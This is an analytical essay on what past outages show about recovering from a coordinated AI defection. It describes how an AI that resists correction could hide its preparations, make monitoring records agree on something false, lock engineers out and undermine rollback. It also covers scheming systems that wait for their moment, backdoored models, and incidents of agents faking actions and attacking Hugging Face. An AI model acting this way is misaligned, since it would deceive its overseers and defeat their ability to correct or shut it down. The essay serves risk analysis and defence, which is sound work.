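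Among accidents, metastable failures come closest to resisting repair. But they resist in the same way every time, so a remedy that works once will generally work again, as Rogers found. An opponent who saw engineers turning requests away could switch to a different attack.

### AI systems as repairers

Engineers increasingly ask AI systems to help them find faults. If an outage also stops the AI system, or if the AI system is itself faulty, they lose that help during the repair.

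Most published systems can't yet repair anything. In *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026) audited 22 systems built on language models. Fourteen only advise a person, six can investigate but not change anything, and two can make changes within narrow limits. Neither of those two has been tested in live service with a controlled comparison that measured whether it improved recovery. The audit covers published systems, so companies may have gone further in private.

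At a London conference in 2026, Alex Palcuie, who works on keeping Claude running at Anthropic, said in *Can Claude Fix Itself?* that since about January he had turned to Claude before his monitoring screens. On New Year's Eve he asked it about a rise in server errors. Claude found that the errors came from requests containing exactly 22 images, that about 200 accounts were sending such requests, and that these accounts belonged to a batch of roughly 4,000 created in the same way. It concluded that this was fraud. Palcuie said he would have treated it as an ordinary bug.

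Claude did worse at explaining causes. When its servers lose their cache, they have to redo a lot of work, and the graphs show requests doubling just as errors appear. Each time, Claude concluded that demand had risen and recommended more servers. Palcuie had corrected it six or seven times. He considers it "superhuman" at gathering information but doesn't trust it to handle incidents, and he can't use it to fix an outage of Claude itself.

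Anthropic also uses Claude as a first responder for failures in its systems for building and testing software. In one example from Anthropic's *Claude on call*, about 44 tests had stopped running, and Claude found that they had disappeared when someone turned on a feature flag that morning.

*Cloud-OpsBench* (Lyu, 2026) tested eleven language models on 754 faults in two sample applications. The best scores were 78 per cent on the first application and 68 per cent on the second. In 33 per cent of cases on the first and 29 per cent on the second, GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken, named the right cause without gathering enough evidence to confirm it. An engineer who gets used to accepting such answers will find it harder to notice a wrong one, whether the AI system is mistaken or trying to mislead.

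Many of these tools also depend on a few suppliers. *OpsAgent* (2025) criticises earlier ones for relying heavily on outside companies' models, such as GPT-4. *TriCalRAG* (2026) tests models that a company can run on its own machines, mainly because logs may contain passwords and customers' details. A local copy would also keep working when the supplier's service is down. But it would have the same flaws as every other copy, so it protects much better against an outage than against a misbehaving model.

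### What an AI system could take away

If an AI system ran much of an organisation's computing and resisted correction, it could probably remove most of the conditions for repair in the first table unless people had prepared. Physical protections would be the hardest for it to defeat.

Repair depends on people seeing what has gone wrong. The system could hide its preparations, as the SolarWinds intruders did, but it couldn't hide that half the organisation had stopped working. People might still mistake the attack for a fault and spend hours on the wrong repair. Outsiders can help because the system doesn't control everything they see. In 2022 the company that distributes Canada's emergency alerts heard about the Rogers outage from the media and contacted Rogers almost two hours before Rogers warned the company.

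Repair is easier when the fault doesn't react to it. An AI system that resists correction would react, so people would need to stop it before starting repairs, by cutting its power or network connection everywhere at once. OpenAI took nine days to find and shut down the last version of its models, on its own computers. Software can't turn a hand-operated switch back on, though it might persuade or deceive the person in charge of the switch. If the same machines run a hospital's records, the hospital also has to be able to manage while they are off.

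Repair often depends on going back to an earlier version. An AI system can't reach backups on disconnected disks, and Maersk's one surviving copy shows how much such backups can matter. Going back to an earlier AI model is less reliable. OpenAI could fix its model's flattery by undoing the update that caused it, but if training has produced a model that seeks influence, its predecessors might have had the same aim. Their good behaviour wouldn't rule this out, because a patient system would have behaved well too. Ordinary software or paper procedures from before the AI system arrived would be safer, if anyone has maintained them.

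An AI system that controls door locks and logins can keep engineers out more thoroughly than Facebook's accident did. Mechanical keys and staff who live near the site would prevent that. Phones on another network, like those Rogers now provides, would let engineers talk, but only if the AI system can't read their messages. If they discussed a repair plan in the company's ordinary chat, the system could read it as soon as the engineers could.

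Repair depends on reliable measurements. In an accident, readings may be missing or misleading, but engineers can compare several and expect the correct ones to agree. An AI system with access to the records could make them all agree on something false. OpenAI's agents had read credentials for the company's monitoring tool, although the actions they faked were small trials. Copying records to a separate machine that accepts new entries but no changes would help. So would simple instruments on the power supply, like the ones that registered the drop in power use at Facebook's data centres, although these measure only how much electricity the servers use and can't show what the servers are doing.

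Repair depends on engineers' skill, which an AI system could erode without any hostile act if it were so useful that engineers stopped practising. The usual protection is a drill like Cloudflare's. Here, engineers would have to run it with the AI tools switched off, and often enough that new staff learn too.

**Outside help.** One AI system in one company could do little to stop rivals from lending SIM cards or investors from lending money, unless those rivals or investors depended on the same system. But it might prevent people from using that help. During the Rogers outage, phones often didn't switch automatically to other networks because Rogers's masts still appeared to be working. Customers could have reached 9-1-1 through another network by removing their SIM cards, but Rogers didn't tell them that.

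## What can be inferred from outages about a coordinated AI defection?

Nearly everything that broke in the outages came back, which supports the hopeful view that a society can live through a correlated breakdown. The worried view is that a capable opponent would do far more damage than a careless mistake and might also prevent the recovery.

### Two kinds of harm

harm = rate of harm × (detection time + containment time) + cost per hour × restoration time

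The first term is the damage done while the fault is still active. The second is the cost of doing without whatever it broke.

Knight Capital lost nearly all of the money while its faulty software was running, not through downtime afterwards. The firm lost just over $10 million a minute for 45 minutes, or about $460 million, and was making markets again the next day. Its revenue in the previous quarter averaged about $4.6 million per trading day, so losing a whole day's revenue would have added only 1 per cent.

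For the CrowdStrike crash the proportions are reversed. If the worldwide cost was $15 billion, as estimated, and the average crashed computer was down for 48 hours (an invented figure), then each computer's downtime cost about $37 an hour, and that of all 8.5 million cost about $310 million an hour. On average, about half of them were down during the 78 minutes before CrowdStrike withdrew the file, so the downtime in that period cost some $200 million, a little over 1 per cent of the total.

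Those 78 minutes still mattered, because they determined how many computers crashed and therefore the cost per hour afterwards. If the computers crashed at a steady rate, withdrawing the file after ten minutes would have spared 87 per cent of them, and presumably about that share of the cost.

| Term | Knight Capital | CrowdStrike crash | What an opponent could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of harm | $10 million a minute | $2.6 million a minute | Choose the most damaging targets and hit them together |
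| Detection and containment | 45 minutes | 78 minutes | Pass the attack off as a fault, and start again when blocked |
| Cost per hour afterwards | at most $0.7 million | $310 million at first | Stop the things people can least do without |
| Restoration | 1 trading day | 48 hours on average (invented) | Destroy backups and interfere with repairs |

If an attacker had used the same update to wipe the same computers, and the average repair had taken two weeks, the cost would have risen sevenfold, to about $105 billion, or roughly eight hours of the world's output. A loss of that size would do little to weaken the hopeful reading. But the update reached less than 1 per cent of Windows computers. Multiplying the cost by 100 to cover all of them gives more than $10 trillion, nearly a tenth of a year's world output. The true figure would probably be higher, because the repairers' own computers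 would be down too.

The formula also fails if restoration never happens. In the breakdown Christiano describes, people can't get rid of the systems that caused it, so the harm has no upper limit.

Christiano uses a product much like the first term in a post on *low stakes alignment*, which asks when developers could safely correct AI systems as they go along. If *ρ* is the most harm a single decision can do, and *k* is the number of decisions a system makes before its developers can retrain it on the results, then *ρk* is the most damage it can do before correction. Retraining can keep up if that is small compared with everything at stake. The goal is for the system to do worse than a well-behaved one, over *T* decisions, by a total roughly proportional to *ρk*√*T*. With *k* = 10 and a million decisions, that is about 10,000*ρ*, or a hundredth of *ρ* per decision. Mathematicians can prove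 such a limit only for kinds of learning simpler than neural networks, though Christiano thinks something similar should hold for neural networks too.

By this standard, the same accident can be low-stakes for one party and high-stakes for another. Knight's 45-minute software failure hardly affected the American economy, but it would have put Knight out of business without a rescue.

Christiano warns that low stakes don't guarantee safety either. Where institutions change slowly, people could gradually lose control through thousands of small changes that nobody understands. Outages provide little evidence about that danger, because people notice them.

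### Fourteen recoveries

The eleven cloud outages compared earlier, together with the failures at Knight, CrowdStrike and Microsoft 365, make 14 cases in which service eventually returned. If each had an independent chance *p* of being permanent, the chance of 14 recoveries in a row would be (1 − *p*)¹⁴. This falls to 5 per cent when

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/14) ≈ 0.19

On their own, 14 recoveries without an exception rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only a risk of permanent failure above 19 per cent per event. Nobody believes that a bad update has a one-in-five chance of ending email for good, but that is because we know how such faults work, not because of the count. The upper bound is about 3 divided by the number of recoveries, so lowering it to 1 in 1,000 would take some 3,000 recoveries without an exception.

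A longer list of outages might include some that did not end in full recovery. Control Plane's tracker listed 62 major cloud outages, and if all 62 had ended in recovery, the upper bound on the rate of failed recovery would fall to about 5 per cent. But drone strikes in the Gulf caused two of them, and six months later AWS had given up on some data and set no date for reopening either region.

The 14 cases are also biased towards recovery, because a company has to survive an outage to publish a careful account of it. A small firm that lost its only copy of its data and closed would probably not appear in any comparison.

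The bound applies only to more events of the same kind. There have been no cases of coordinated AI defection, so any probability from 0 to 100 per cent remains possible.

### Systems that choose their moment

Ordinary software faults, such as the race condition that took down DynamoDB, occur whether or not people can recover from them, so past outages are a reasonable guide to future ones. But an AI system that seeks influence might behave differently depending on whether people could recover.

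The selection problem in Christiano's argument is that a system has a reason to behave while people can still correct it, so the failures they see in that period are a poor guide to what it would do once they couldn't. Suppose a system values a successful defection at nine times what it would lose by being shut down, and let *q* be the chance that people couldn't reverse the defection. Defecting is worthwhile if 9*q* is greater than 1 − *q*, which means *q* above 10 per cent, and below that the system acts just as a loyal one would.

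Karnofsky names two versions of the problem in Cold Takes' *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*. The King Lear problem is that good behaviour under someone's power may not last once the power changes hands, as Lear found after giving his kingdom to two flattering daughters. The Lance Armstrong problem is that a clean record may only reflect skill at hiding misconduct. Investigators exposed Armstrong's doping years after his cycling victories. In Karnofsky's story, an executive points to a chart on which worrying incidents become rarer as AI systems become more powerful. A colleague replies that the systems may just have become better at not getting caught, which would produce the same chart.

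Christiano described in his 2023 talk how training might produce such a system. A system trained to get good ratings might start by flattering people, then write code that fools the tests, then falsify logs, then tamper with a server so that engineers can't find out what happened. If people eventually discover each trick and mark it down, all of these count as mistakes in training. Christiano doubts that people would see a steady progression from small offences to large ones, whether the system then learns honesty or better concealment.

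There may also be little time to observe how AI systems behave after the balance of power shifts. In the comments under *What failure looks like*, Carl Shulman objected that the post played down the military force these systems would end up with. Christiano replied that failure would probably come soon after it became possible, well before AI systems could defeat a united humanity in open war.

### Would there be warnings?

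A scheming AI system might wait patiently, but some would presumably misjudge their chances and act too early or clumsily. The more likely a scheming system is to slip, the more reassuring a clean record is. In an invented example, experts think there is a 10 per cent chance that a family of AI models secretly seeks influence. If such models had a 50 per cent chance of giving themselves away each year, and loyal models never looked guilty, five clean years would cut the estimate to about 0.3 per cent. If such models were patient enough never to slip, the estimate would stay at 10 per cent.

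The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were clumsy by this standard, since they wrote down what they were doing and why. Christiano said in his talk that if the dangers he described were real, people would probably get clear experimental evidence in advance. But finding clumsy systems doesn't rule out careful ones. Developers may also respond to each incident by training the next model against the behaviour they caught, which Karnofsky fears would teach models to hide better.

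It is also unclear whether many systems would act together. If success needs ten systems and each independently has a 1 in 2 chance of joining, the chance that all ten join is about 1 in 1,000. If the ten are copies that always reach the same decision, the chance is 1 in 2. Real copies would fall somewhere in between, because they work on different tasks with different information, and any messages they exchange to coordinate might expose them.

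AI systems could defect at the same time without a shared plan. In China after 1916, many rival commanders seized territory for themselves once central authority had collapsed.

A third reply is that warnings give people time to build defences. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* predicts that loss of control will emerge gradually, so people who detect it early can intervene. On its severity scale, level 4 includes widespread incidents and evidence that systems are strategically concealing something, and at level 5 corrective measures no longer work. A post about *preparing for a warning shot* is more cautious, calling partial or ambiguous signals before a catastrophe "increasingly plausible" without claiming that they are likely or would be enough.

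Outages give this reply some support. Companies fix the faults that hurt them, and Cloudflare's failures became smaller after its repair programme. But similar faults recurred elsewhere, and OpenAI's staff saw an alert in June 2026 and let the test continue. In Karnofsky's story, people also see alarming signs, such as AI systems at a bank cooperating in a theft, but carry on because they fear falling behind competitors. By the time they understand one incident, developers have replaced the AI system behind it with a better one.

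A warning is less useful if nobody can explain it. The Algorithmic Bridge contrasts CrowdStrike's well-understood software with AI, and borrows the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain's term *intellectual debt* for using something that works before knowing why it works. Its example is a chess-playing robot arm that broke a seven-year-old's finger. It argues that nobody knew how to prevent a repeat except by scrapping the arm. Investigators of the Hugging Face attack learned a good deal about the agents' motives by reading their written reasoning, so the claim that people learn "pretty much nothing" from AI failures is too strong. The investigators would have learned much less if the agents had been trying to mislead them.

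### Safeguards that fail together

Developers hope to stop AI misbehaviour by using several safeguards at once, so that one catches what another misses. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much this depends on the safeguards having different weaknesses. Suppose ten safeguards each fail 10 per cent of the time, and harm occurs only if all ten fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of harm is 1 in 10 billion. If the safeguards always fail together, it is 1 in 10, the same as with a single safeguard.

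Even a small shared weakness can undo most of the benefit of having several safeguards. If there is a 1 per cent chance (an invented figure) of some condition that defeats all ten, the chance of harm is at least 1 per cent, a hundred million times what it would be if they failed independently. A mediocre safeguard can therefore be more useful than a good one. Suppose the first safeguard fails 10 per cent of the time. If a second fails 5 per cent of the time, but only when the first does, both fail 5 per cent of the time. If the second instead fails 30 per cent of the time, independently of the first, both fail 3 per cent of the time.

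CrowdStrike's outage shows how checks that seem independent can share the same gap, even in ordinary software. The company relied on its test cases, the Content Validator and its record of earlier successful files, but none of these had involved running a real pattern in the 21st field on a working sensor.

Dung and Mai compared seven ways of making AI systems safe against seven conditions under which they might fail. Three of the cheapest are training on people's ratings, training on another AI system's ratings, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. All three could fail if a model learns early to fake good behaviour, or if judging an answer is about as hard as producing it. They also share almost all their other weaknesses.

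Dung and Mai think two other methods would complement each other. In *debate*, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. This might expose a deceptive system, but it could fail if the debaters collude. In *representation engineering*, developers find patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty and adjust them. This doesn't depend on other AI systems being honest, but it could fail against early deception. Both methods still face the King Lear problem, because they need good behaviour in training to carry over to new situations.

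This analysis rests on theory and judgement, and Dung and Mai call it highly exploratory, but there is some experimental support for the worry. Hubinger and colleagues (2024), whom they cite, gave a model a backdoor that made it misbehave only when a certain trigger appeared, and several standard kinds of safety training together failed to remove it. Fastly's bug also needed a trigger, and did nothing until one customer chose certain settings.

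Dung and Mai also suggest keeping some methods in reserve, so that developers can switch to them if, for example, models start resisting shutdown. This is the closest thing in their paper to a rollback.

### Ending a defection

In some ways a defection could be easier to end than the CrowdStrike crash. Technicians had to repair crashed computers in thousands of places, but the most capable AI models mostly run in a limited number of large data centres. If operators cut the power there, every copy in those buildings would stop. This would not stop models that anyone can download and run elsewhere, or copies that have already escaped to other machines.

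Responders who knew that AI systems were attacking them would probably also accept more drastic measures and be much quicker to disconnect systems. In an ordinary outage, engineers try to keep as much running as they can. Knight's staff looked for the fault while the router kept trading, although leaving it on cost more than $600 million an hour and disconnecting it would have cost at most about $0.7 million an hour in lost revenue.

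Officials would first have to know that AI systems had defected. In the Microsoft 365 outage, engineers took three hours to tell a shortage of servers from a surge in traffic. A mistaken shutdown would also cost more as the world came to depend more on AI. If AI systems did a third of the world's work, switching them all off would cost about $110 billion a day at 2026 levels of output, not counting deaths in hospitals that relied on them. An official with ambiguous evidence might well wait before ordering a shutdown.

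Christiano described the extreme case on the podcast AXRP (2021). If people delegate their work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees, he said, eventually "you're not going to be able to roll back those changes", because almost everyone doing anything in the world, by then mostly AI systems, would oppose it. In *What failure looks like* he also imagines military leaders whose order is ignored, and whose attempts to respond then fail in the same way. He expects that many people would sympathise with the AI systems, so the person able to shut them down might side with them.

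An opponent could also hide its preparations and adapt to the repairs. If several companies' models defected at once, customers couldn't simply move to a competitor. No outage has tested recovery under all these conditions combined.

### What carries over

The table applies these points to the measurements. "Too optimistic" means the figure makes a defection look easier to notice, stop or recover from than it probably would be.

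| Measured quantity | Use for judging AI defection | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Dormant period: 14 days to about 7 years | Shows that a problem can pass tests and a staged rollout and stay hidden | Too optimistic, because a system that chooses its moment could wait longer |
| Detection of crashes: minutes | Fair guide to how fast people would notice an open attack | Too optimistic about noticing preparations or recognising the cause |
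| Dwell time of spies: median 122 days | Better guide to hidden preparation | Too optimistic, because it leaves out intruders nobody found |
| First harm to containment in cloud outages: median about 2 hours | Weak guide | Too pessimistic if cutting power to a few sites is enough, too optimistic if copies run elsewhere or adapt |
| Restoration after cloud outages: median about 2 hours | Applies only if nothing is destroyed and the opponent is gone | Much too optimistic |
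| Return to normal after destructive attacks: median at least 34 days | Better guide to rebuilding | Too optimistic where attackers had left, although famous attacks are worse than typical ones |
| Cost: less than a day's output | Doesn't carry over | Too optimistic, because competitors and helpers kept working |
| Permanent failures: none in 14 | Doesn't carry over | Too optimistic if read as evidence about an opponent |
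| Detection of AI misbehaviour: hours to months | Most direct evidence, for today's systems | Too optimistic about systems that hide from people, though perhaps too pessimistic where the usual monitoring was off |
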